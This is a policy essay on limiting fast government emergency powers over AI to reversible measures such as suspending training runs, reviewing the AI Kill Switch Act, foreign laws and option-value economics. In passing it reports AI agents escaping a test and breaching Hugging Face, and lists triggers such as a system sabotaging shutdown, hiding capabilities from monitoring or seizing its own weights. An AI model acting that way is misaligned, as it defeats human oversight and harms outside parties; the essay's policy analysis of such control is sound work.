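# Limiting fast emergency powers over AI to actions that can be undone

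## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Emergency powers are legal powers that let a government act before the hearing, vote or consultation it would normally need. Many constitutions grant and limit them. In South Africa, for example, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly votes to extend it. Few such powers exist for artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Law of Stop*, a study of the legal power to halt running systems, Perez (2026) finds no American law specific to AI that lets an official do this. Officials who need to act quickly have to use laws written for other purposes, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make the developer Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models.

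One proposal for filling the gap sorts the possible actions into two tiers by whether they can be undone. In the first tier, an official could issue an emergency order (a binding instruction that takes effect before any hearing or vote), but only to impose a temporary measure from a short list of reversible ones. The official could suspend a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model), isolate a cluster (cut a large group of linked processors off from outside networks), or restrict access to a finished model. The second tier, which requires deliberation first, covers deleting a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), seizing a company, and nationalizing compute (taking the processors and data centres into public ownership).

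A measure counts as reversible if the people and systems it affects can return, with tolerable losses, to nearly the position they would have had without it. It is irreversible if no later order or payment can undo its main effects. The rule does not forbid drastic, permanent action. A legislature that had heard the evidence could still vote to nationalize every large data centre in the country, but one official could not do so overnight. By contrast, the New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* called it reasonable to declare a national emergency at once, and defensible for the president to use war powers to take "just enough control" of companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

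### What an order would act on

A training run lasts weeks or months on a compute cluster, whose processors are mostly specialized chips called GPUs. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes 10,000 or 100,000 of them, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The developer decides what the run computes and when it stops, but may not own the machines. Amazon, for instance, reportedly supplies computing to Anthropic, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. An order to suspend a run would therefore go to the developer, while an order to isolate a cluster might have to go to an owner who doesn't know what its customers are computing.

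The training run produces the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough processors can run the model. During training, the developer also saves checkpoints, which are states from which the run can resume. Checkpoints make a suspension seem to do little damage, because engineers can save the latest state, stop the machines, and resume later. The developer controls both the weights and the checkpoints, though another company may store them.

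Model weights are easy to copy. Barnett puts the weights of the leading openly published models at about one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to transfer over a one-gigabit connection. Ordinary training also spreads many copies across different machines before a model is released. Barnett concludes that nobody yet knows how to verify that every copy is gone. A company that obeys a deletion order can therefore lose its model permanently even though a copy someone took a week earlier still exists.

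Inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs, needs far less hardware than training, perhaps a single cluster of a few GPUs. Many customers use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The weights never leave those servers, as Rozenshtein points out, so the developer can cut off one account or all of them. A developer that has published its weights no longer has this control, because anyone who downloaded them can run the model on their own machines, and an order to the developer won't stop them.

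### Too late, or wrongly

An official facing an AI system that may be dangerous can act too late or act when no action is needed. Perez illustrates both errors with the stop button on an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. But anyone can press the button and stop the escalator instantly, and a needless stop can injure riders.

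Delay can also let an AI system spread to where officials can't shut it down. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) note in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down a system is fairly simple while it stays inside data centres and much harder once it has spread to personal computers. Officials can't count on a clear warning either. Barnett argues that nobody can tell what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, and that governments may recognize a point of no return only after passing it, so he wants them to act early.

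The power to act early is of limited use without information. In July 2026 some 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools, broke out of a test at OpenAI and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI took days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, an official with every first-tier power would not have known whom to give orders to.

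Perez also tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful system. He had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 recorded incidents, and in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped anything. That figure probably overstates the problem, because a database of harms may leave out systems that were stopped before they did any. The cases also include deepfakes and fraud, which are far from the catastrophes that emergency powers are meant for. His breakdown of the causes is more useful. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, usually nobody had the legal authority to act in cases of informational, economic and societal harm, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means. A new legal power would address only the lack of authority.

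Fast emergency powers can also be abused or used in error. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay urging governments to build the capacity to regulate AI before they regulate it heavily, Winter and Bullock (2026) accept that the classic catastrophes call for quick and decisive executive action, but they left wider emergency powers out of their recommendations. They cite the contract dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which, as they read it, the government turned powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company that had taken a lawful negotiating position. Yet a government might badly want to take the steps officials took or threatened, such as shutting a developer out of defence supply chains or forcing it to modify a model, in a real emergency. Even officials acting in good faith can use such powers wrongly, for example because they misread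 a test result.

Officials who must wait for proof will sometimes act too late, but letting them act on weak evidence means they will sometimes stop a harmless system. The two-tier rule accepts weak evidence when a wrong order would do little lasting damage, and requires stronger evidence otherwise.

### Four parts that do different work

Speed, reversibility, narrow specification and later deliberation are easy to confuse because the phrase "temporary emergency measure" seems to imply all four. A power can have any three and still fail because it lacks the fourth.

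An emergency power can fail because it is too slow. For example, a security team might find an intruder copying the weights of an unreleased model, which takes an afternoon. The official has a power to isolate the cluster that is reversible, precisely worded and open to review, but the statute requires ten days' notice before it can be used.

The problem arises when an official can act quickly and the action can't be undone. For example, an official might order a developer to delete a named model at once, with a court hearing a week later. If the judge then finds that the evidence was wrong, but the developer has already deleted every copy, the model can't be restored and the judge can only decide who was at fault.

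A vague emergency power can do harm even when every order made under it is brief. Suppose a minister may take "any temporary measure necessary for AI safety" for fourteen days, after which a court reviews it. The minister could switch off one company's products and leave a rival's equally capable ones running, and the court would struggle to find that this exceeded a power with no stated limits. Rozenshtein made a similar complaint about the June 2026 order, which he called "standardless", and he wants Congress to set standards and a defined process.

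The opposite combination is a precise power with no end date. An official might suspend one named training run, with its checkpoints saved, and be able to lift the order at any time. But if nobody has to review the case, the order can stand until the company abandons the project. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, lists the actions an official may order and requires the company to preserve its weights, but sets no end date for an order. The usual remedy is a sunset, a date on which a power or order expires unless someone renews it. Renewal can become a habit, though, as it did in Egypt, which was under emergency rule continuously from 1981 to 2012.

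### Who would deliberate

"Deliberation" could mean a court, a legislative vote or a board with several members. Courts are the most readily available check on a first-tier order. A proposed amendment in the United Kingdom would let the government order data centres to shut down in an emergency. TechRound, citing *Computer Weekly*, reports that operators would get notice wherever possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. A judge is independent of the official who issued the order and can demand to see the evidence. But judges rule on whether an order was lawful, and they are poorly suited to deciding whether a country should own its data centres.

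A legislature can decide on second-tier actions and fund them, but it is slow. Winter and Bullock note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a second-tier action that needs a statute may in practice never happen. Whether that is a flaw depends on how often one expects such actions to be right. A board whose members vote, like the US Securities and Exchange Commission, could employ technical staff, hear secret evidence and meet within days. No appointee could act alone, although the board might do little to restrain a president who picked all its members.

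Whichever body is responsible, the rule must also specify whether a temporary order lapses or continues if that body does not act. If the legislature is deadlocked, an order that lapses by default will end, perhaps while the danger continues, while one that continues by default will become permanent.

A legislature can do some of the deliberation before an emergency. A pre-authorized measure is an action that the legislature has approved in advance for use when stated conditions are met, and the first tier is in effect a list of these. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that governments should have agreements ready "off the shelf", because decision-makers in a crisis have little time and should not negotiate from scratch. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) applies similar thinking to developers, who would announce beforehand which dangerous capabilities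 they will test for, what result triggers a stronger response, and which security measures follow. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines the US government's readiness, borrows from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where planners prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or date. Because the legislature has already debated the types of action on the list, an emergency order skips only the debate about whether the particular case warrants one.

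The rule works if a legislature can define the two tiers in advance, clearly enough that an official in a hurry cannot reclassify an action. Some actions are hard to classify. A checkpoint restores a suspended computation but not the weeks a developer lost to a competitor, and the definition of a reversible measure refers to the position the developer would have had without the order. A seized company, on the other hand, may go back to its owners in working order. If the statute leaves such cases open, the official who wants to act will classify them, under pressure and with an interest in the answer.

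## Which fast powers over AI do governments have or propose?

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department moved against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security. It also directs officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. But as Perez points out, section 3(c) bars reading the scheme as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and no other part of the order lets an official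 halt a deployment.

The government can still ask AI companies to delay a release. In June, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, under protest, and the only legal basis was a set of voluntary agreements. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September recommends internal controls and outside audits but has no provision for stopping a system. An official who wants to compel a company has to use older statutes.

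### What the older American statutes allow

Export controls come closest to a fast power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before controlled goods, software or technology go abroad or to a foreign person inside the United States. The department can impose that requirement on a single company overnight by sending it an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein thinks such a letter was probably the basis of the June order, which the government has not published. The Act exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge an agency in court. The Act has no expiry date, and a licence requirement can stand until the department lifts it.

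How far this power reaches depends on what counts as the export. Rozenshtein argues that a control on a model's weights fits the statute best, but it would not reach API customers. It would mainly shut out the developer's own foreign engineers, perhaps including those needed to repair the fault. The rules arguably allow a control on dangerous outputs, because they define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. It is very unclear whether using a model remotely is an export, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access.

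Even on the widest reading, an export order controls who may use a model, not whether the model runs. A developer able to check users' nationality could keep serving Americans. Nor would the order stop an AI system in a Virginia data centre that its operator could no longer control.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 also focuses on foreign threats. Once the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, he can block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He could use this power quickly against a foreign company renting an American cluster, but it fits badly when an American model malfunctions at home. Blocking freezes an asset but leaves the owner's title intact, so it belongs in the first tier if brief. Confiscation belongs in the second, and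 the Act allows it only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to perform contracts needed for national defence ahead of other work. An official might use the Act to claim a cluster's processors for government work, which would stop any commercial training run on them. Congress wrote these powers to get things produced, and they don't depend on whether an AI system is dangerous. A short allocation is reversible, but one that lasted for years would come close to nationalizing compute. Most of the Act expires on a fixed date unless Congress extends it, but it sets no standard end date for individual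 orders.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is, according to Perez, the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers an AI system that meets three conditions. The computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, its operator offers it to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar, and the operator earned at least $500 million from it, counting affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Operators that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security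 would update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

Unless regulators treat successive models as one technology, the revenue test would at first exclude newly released models from the bill, because they earned nothing the year before. The bill also excludes models still in training, because nobody is offering them to customers yet.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical means to stop inference, terminate users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures for when there is evidence of a credible risk. These include throttling the system's speed or computing power, disabling one capability, and moving services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to weigh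 the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure.

An emergency order requires a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds, which require no proven harm, include a system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down, concealing a capability or action from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

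Incidents during red-teaming (adversarial testing) or other structured tests don't count. Anadolu Agency notes that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, occurred during an evaluation and so might not have triggered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not yet released. The safeguard bypass behind the June order probably wouldn't have qualified either, since researchers demonstrated it without any reported loss.

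The Secretary must also determine that an incident "has occurred". Evidence of a credible risk would be enough for the graduated measures that companies must be ready to take, but not for a government order. An official who learned that a model was likely to escape its operator's control would have no power under the bill until the model did something on the list.

The Secretary alone decides, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto the order. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and it "may include" any of the four actions the company must be able to perform. The text doesn't require the Secretary to try milder actions first, although Anadolu Agency describes officials limiting access or disabling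 a capability before they resort to a shutdown. A Secretary who thought an incident grave enough could begin with the shutdown. The words "may include" also leave the list open, so a court would have to decide whether the Secretary could order something else, such as the suspension of a training run. This open list is a serious departure from the two-tier rule, which depends on a closed list.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of how it ran), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. The duty to preserve weights is the bill's best protection against an irreversible mistake, because it in effect prevents the Secretary from ordering their deletion. The duty does not cover checkpoints from an interrupted training run.

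| Measure named in the bill | Tier | What the classification depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account, user or pattern of use | First | The company can restore access |
| Throttle speed, access or computing power | First | The order has an end date |
| Disable one capability | First | The company keeps the earlier configuration |
| Move dependent services to a backup or earlier version | First | The backup works |
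| Stop inference or suspend the system | First | The order has an end date, and critical services have a substitute |
| Terminate user access | Unclear | "Terminate" could mean a pause or the permanent closing of accounts |
| Shut down the system | Unclear | The bill does not define a shutdown; it is first-tier only if the company can restart the system |

None of the main second-tier measures appears in the bill.

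A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. The petition fails if the Secretary doesn't answer it within five days. The company can also seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Fines, which require notice and a hearing, run up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The Secretary must report on each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and gives Congress no vote.

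The bill does not make orders expire, require the Secretary to review them, or specify what a company must show before it can restart its system. An order ends only if the Secretary lifts it or the company wins a challenge against it.

### Support, objections and prospects

In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu argues for the bill by saying that powerful systems can go rogue or resist human intervention, and that the government needs clear authority and a process for shutting them down. Moran wants AI to keep advancing while people keep the means to control it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, points out that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can switch them off. His point is a good argument for the duty to maintain the means of shutdown, but a weaker one for an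 open-ended power to order a shutdown.

The press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu includes the commercial argument that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will ship faster and win customers in higher-stakes markets. But if customers reliably rewarded that ability, there would be less need for a law requiring developers to build it.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill immediately to deal with a cyber intrusion, and thinks officials are far more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum when they might otherwise have competed on safety, and fears that American developers would lose ground to Chinese ones that the law doesn't bind. He has free-speech concerns about a switch over an information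 system too, and a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly over such concerns.

Thierer's doubt about speed is well founded for incidents whose origin is unknown, as it was at first in the Hugging Face breach. It is weaker when a developer knows that its own model is malfunctioning and will not act, because officials would then know whom to order. His claim about a legal minimum is a prediction that one could test by checking whether companies currently exceed what the bill would require. Whether officials would misuse the power depends a good deal on drafting, and the open list and missing end date support his concern.

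The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published a different kind of objection to the June order. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, accepts that Congress should create a statutory power but wants written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, set timelines, and an appeal. She would have preferred officials to tell Anthropic about the bypass in confidence, give it a defined period to repair its safeguards, and escalate only if that failed. In her view, they could also have restricted the specific behaviour that worried them before cutting off a whole model. She makes an exception for credible risks of catastrophic harm.

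That exception covers most of the situations an emergency power is meant for, so her procedure is best read as a rule for lesser cases. She also proposes that officials first show that the capability isn't already available from openly published or foreign models, because otherwise a restriction only moves users to those models. This test makes sense when the worry is what people might do with a model, but not when a system is acting outside its operator's control, since that system is just as dangerous if a rival has built something equally capable.

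By 19 October the bill had twelve cosponsors in the U.S. House of Representatives, two of them Republicans. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, a member will have to reintroduce it. A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, deals with transparency, audits and incident reporting. Much of the argument over that bill is about whether federal rules should displace state ones.

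The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new bipartisan AI safety caucus, co-chaired by Moran, and a business leaders' group that wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. These are signs of interest, but Lieu's bill had not reached a floor vote as of late November.

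### Order powers in other countries

The European Union's AI Act gives powers over dangerous AI systems to national market surveillance authorities, the kind of regulator that takes unsafe goods off sale. Under Article 79, if an authority finds that a non-compliant system poses a risk, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator fails to act, the authority can impose provisional measures. Article 80 covers systems that a provider has wrongly classed as not high-risk. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but still endanger people, and Article 83 covers formal failures such as a missing safety mark.

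Fifteen working days is three weeks, which is far too long if someone is copying a model's weights. Under Article 79 of the Act, a provisional measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months. If a measure is disputed and the Commission upholds it, Article 81 requires the other member states to restrict the system too. A provisional order can therefore become lasting and spread across the Union, in the first case because nobody objected.

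Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, meaning one on which many different products run. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall can include disabling a system's use, but no regulator may operate the stop button that Article 14 requires in high-risk systems, which is for the human overseer assigned by the system's user. Restriction and withdrawal would be first-tier measures if they had an end date, but these articles do not require one.

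South Korea has a faster power in Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Unlike the American Secretary, the official would not have to wait for an incident. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole government and no dedicated institution supports it. The science minister can only recommend that developers build the shutdown function, so an agency might order a shutdown that the developer cannot carry out. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the government order a violator to stop or correct a violation, but only after an investigation.

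Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, comes nearest to a tiered design. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to repair, temporarily suspend or recall the system, and lets state agencies require temporary suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary. The law calls the suspension temporary, as a first-tier measure would be, but Article 12 sets no maximum length. Article 35 gives systems that were already running time to comply, and during that time the authority can suspend or terminate any that pose a risk of serious harm. Termination can be permanent, but the law lets the same authority order it with no more deliberation than suspension requires.

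Perez reads China's provisions as mainly a means of controlling information. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators can order a service suspended if its provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. Since July 2026, providers of chatbots that imitate human interaction must themselves limit or stop the service when they discover a major security threat, and must store the relevant records. Regulators can have parts of such a service suspended, and can order the provider to stop the service if it refuses to make corrections. These orders cut off public access to a service, but the model behind it may keep running.

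The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026. The proposed amendment on emergency shutdowns is unusual because it would act on data centres. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an AI agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. No law in his survey covers the servers, processors or electricity. A British minister with the proposed power could stop a system whose developer was abroad, uncooperative or unknown, if officials knew which building it was in. But a data centre may serve hundreds of unrelated customers. The machines could be turned back on, but the shutdown could still do permanent harm to, for example, a hospital that lost its records system for a day. Notice to the operator or a court challenge would do little for customers whose services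 had already gone down.

### The forty-instrument survey

Perez looked for stopping provisions in forty instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' safety policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement: the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws, Vietnam's law, and California's AI Transparency Act. He counted a provision if it gave an authority power to order a halt, made a private party carry one out, or required a system to be stoppable. He left out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and accepts that the list is probably incomplete.

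The count of seven overstates how many of these provisions are relevant to emergencies. The Californian provision requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping a system in operation, and in the EU that power rests with private parties. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to stop training runs as well as finished models.

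None of the forty fully specifies what a developer must preserve when it stops, or when it may start again. The Chinese chatbot rules require developers to keep records, and the American bill would also require them to keep model weights. There is even less detail about restarting. The Commerce Department lifted its June controls after Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass, but the two sides settled the terms in private letters so, as Maldonado complains, other developers can't tell what they would have to do to get their own models back.

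## Why should an action that can be undone need less deliberation?

The most developed answer comes from environmental economics. In the early 1970s, economists studied how a government should decide whether to build on wild land without knowing what the land will be worth. A government that leaves a forest alone this year can still build there next year, but one that builds can't get the forest back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that this asymmetry strengthens the case for postponing construction when better information is expected. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

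Analysts commonly replaced each unknown benefit with its average forecast and compared the totals. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. The average forecast doesn't account for what planners will learn later, which they can use only if they haven't already made an irreversible choice, such as cutting down a forest.

### Option value

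The standard model has two periods. In the first, a planner either builds or holds off. He then learns what the land is worth, and if he held off he can still build in the second period. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the gain from keeping the choice open as a difference between two averages. If B is the benefit in the second period and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true, weighted by probability, then:

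Option value = E[max{B(keep), B(build)}] − max{E[B(keep)], E[B(build)]}

In the first term, the planner learns the truth and then picks the better course. In the second, he picks the course that looks better on average before learning the truth. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns the truth can ignore it and make the same choice he would have made without it.

Economists also call this quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea of option value that depends on risk aversion. *Information and the Concept of Option Value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes it from the ordinary value of information. Quasi-option value is what information is worth if the planner has not yet built, because a planner who has already cleared the forest gains nothing by learning how valuable it was.

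*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) works through a partly hypothetical case about a mountain tract in Mexico where a wild perennial relative of corn grows. It assumes a 25 percent chance that preserving the tract would bring any benefit from a new kind of corn, and a 90 percent chance that developing it would pay. The expected future benefits were about $3.1 billion for development and $0.76 billion for preservation. Even so, the option value was $328 million, so development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. Option value makes an irreversible action harder to justify, but a large enough benefit can still justify it.

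Dixit and Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds something like a stock option, and it gives up the option when it builds. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an example in which a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Investing now brings an average gain of 1. Waiting, and investing only if the news is good, brings an average gain of 1.5, but one period later. Waiting is better only if a gain next period is worth more than two-thirds of the same gain today. Pindyck finds that with moderate uncertainty a firm should build much less capacity than it would if it could reverse the investment.

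Fisher treated the two versions of option value as equivalent, but Traeger shows that they can differ. Quasi-option value measures what the planner gains by learning, before subtracting the losses from waiting. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net gain over the best now-or-never choice, so the planner should wait if it is positive. A positive quasi-option value isn't enough to justify waiting, because the losses from waiting may exceed the value of what the planner learns.

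Waiting therefore makes sense only if new information will arrive in the meantime, that information could change the decision, and the losses from waiting are tolerable. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

### Suspend, delete or let it run

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If it is, leaving it running will cause a loss of $1 billion. Deleting the model prevents that loss but costs $200 million. Suspending it for a week costs $5 million and reveals whether it is dangerous, and the official then deletes it only if it is.

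Letting the model run has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Deleting it causes a loss of 200 whether or not it is dangerous. Suspending it first has an expected loss of 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 25, by far the lowest of the three. In the formula, the option value is 80, because learning whether the model is dangerous cuts the expected loss from 100, the best the official could do without knowing, to 20. Suspending the model to find out causes a loss of only 5.

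| Probability that the model is catastrophic | Let it run | Delete now | Suspend, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 990 | 200 | 203 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 200 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 200 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 200 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 200 | 5.2 |

At a probability of 0.001, letting the model run is best. The option value is still positive, at 0.8, but it is smaller than the loss of 5 from suspending the model. Being able to undo a suspension is therefore not enough to justify ordering one. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected a similar mistake by another economist, who had confused option value with the net benefit of preservation. Only the net benefit can be negative.

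With these numbers, suspension is the best choice at any probability between 0.625 and 97.5 percent. If the official had to choose between deleting the model and leaving it alone, deletion would make sense only above 20 percent. Adding the option of a suspension that does little harm therefore lowers the probability at which the official should step in by a factor of 32. This is the strongest argument for letting officials suspend a model on weak evidence.

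The upper limit follows from a rule derived in Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980). An investor should commit irreversibly only if the loss from delay exceeds the probability that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. In the example, waiting another week causes a loss of 5. There is a 0.9 chance that the week will show deletion to be a mistake, and the mistake would cause a loss of 200, so the expected loss from rushing is 180.

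The loss of 1,000 doesn't affect this comparison, because a dangerous model does no damage while a suspension holds. A bigger potential catastrophe is therefore no reason to delete the model sooner. An official who says that a model is too dangerous merely to suspend must think that the suspension could fail, for instance because someone might steal the weights before the week ends. That risk is a good reason to secure the weights, but it is a reason to delete them only if nobody can secure them.

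### From waiting to acting

The economists' argument supports deliberation before a deletion more directly than it supports a fast suspension. In the Paris example, the reversible choice was to leave the forest alone, which didn't require an order from anyone. Suspending a model is an intervention, with costs for the developer and its customers. A supporter of faster authority needs a further argument, which runs roughly as follows:

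1. A wrong order costs less if officials can undo it.
2. A later review can find the wrong orders and correct them.
3. The reviewers will know more than the official did when issuing the order.

Conclusion: officials may issue reversible orders with little deliberation, and deliberate afterwards.

The example gives some support for the conclusion. If a hearing could instantly establish whether the model was dangerous, holding it before a suspension would cut the expected loss from 25 to 20, a saving of 5. Holding it before a deletion would cut the expected loss from 200 to 20, a saving of 180, so the hearing would be worth 36 times as much. Deliberation is valuable because it prevents mistakes, so it is less valuable when those mistakes would be small.

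But real hearings take time, and the argument also assumes that something bad could happen before the hearing ends. Otherwise the official could hold the hearing first and lose nothing. In the example, the official can learn the truth only by suspending the model. In practice, investigators might study a copy while the original keeps running. That would avoid the loss of 5 from a suspension, but a dangerous model might do its damage during the week. If the probability that the model is dangerous is 0.1, leaving it running is better when a dangerous model has less than about a one-in-sixteen chance of causing the catastrophe within the week.

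An official therefore needs evidence that the danger exists and that it is close. A model that might help someone build a weapon in two years could be very dangerous and still leave time for a hearing. South Korea's requirement of imminent harm is one such condition.

### Cheap errors can add up

In the example, a wrong suspension causes a loss of 5 and a wrong deletion causes a loss of 200. Wrong suspensions would do more total damage if officials made more than forty times as many of them as wrong deletions. Suppose officials suspended a thousand models, each with a probability of 0.001 of being catastrophic. On average, the suspensions would cause a loss of 5,000 and deleting the one dangerous model would add 200, to avoid a loss of 1,000.

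Even officials acting in good faith have a reason to order too many suspensions. The public would blame them for a catastrophe they failed to stop, but the developer and its customers pay for a needless pause. An official who treated the pause as free would suspend a model at any probability above zero. (Officials who use the power for other ends are a separate problem.)

Overuse would be hard to detect from the record, because even a well-run system would produce many false alarms. If officials suspended models that each had a 0.625 percent chance of being harmful, the lowest probability at which suspension is justified, 159 of every 160 suspended models would be harmless. A critic could cite the 159 as proof that the officials were reckless, and the officials could correctly reply that the policy was still justified.

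The calculation also requires a more precise probability than anyone can estimate. Suspension is right if the probability of catastrophe is one in a hundred but not if it is one in a thousand, and nobody can reliably tell those apart for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Courts face a similar problem when they estimate who will win a case before granting a temporary injunction, but they can draw on earlier cases. A legislature can reduce the problem by tying each measure to events that an official can observe, such as a model copying its own weights. The official then has to establish that the event happened, which is easier than estimating a small probability. But if the legislature chooses the wrong events, officials will make the same mistake every time.

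### The review may never come

The figure of 5 holds only if somebody reviews the evidence after a week and lifts the suspension if the model is safe. If nobody does, the developer may eventually give up on the model, and the loss will be about as large as from a deletion. Suppose the loss from an unreviewed suspension is 205, with 5 for the first week and 200 for the lost model. At a probability of 0.1, suspending is then better than doing nothing only if the chance of a proper review is above 58 percent. Below that, the official should leave the model running, even though engineers could in principle restart a suspended model at any moment.

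An automatic end date makes a review more likely, because the official has to justify the order again or it lapses. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such date.

A reviewer can still fail to correct a mistake. A reviewer who lifts the pause on a model that later does harm will be blamed more than one who extends the pause, so reviewers have much the same reason for caution as the official did. Reviewers also see only the orders that officials issued, so they can't correct an official's failure to suspend a dangerous model, which matters a great deal if the harm is permanent.

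### A week may reveal nothing

In the example, a week always reveals the truth. Suppose it only sometimes does, and the official lets the model run if there is still no answer. At a probability of 0.1, suspension is still worthwhile if the chance of an answer is above 6.25 percent, because so much is at stake. At a probability of 0.01, that chance has to be above 62.5 percent. The weaker the evidence, the more confident officials need to be that a pause will produce an answer.

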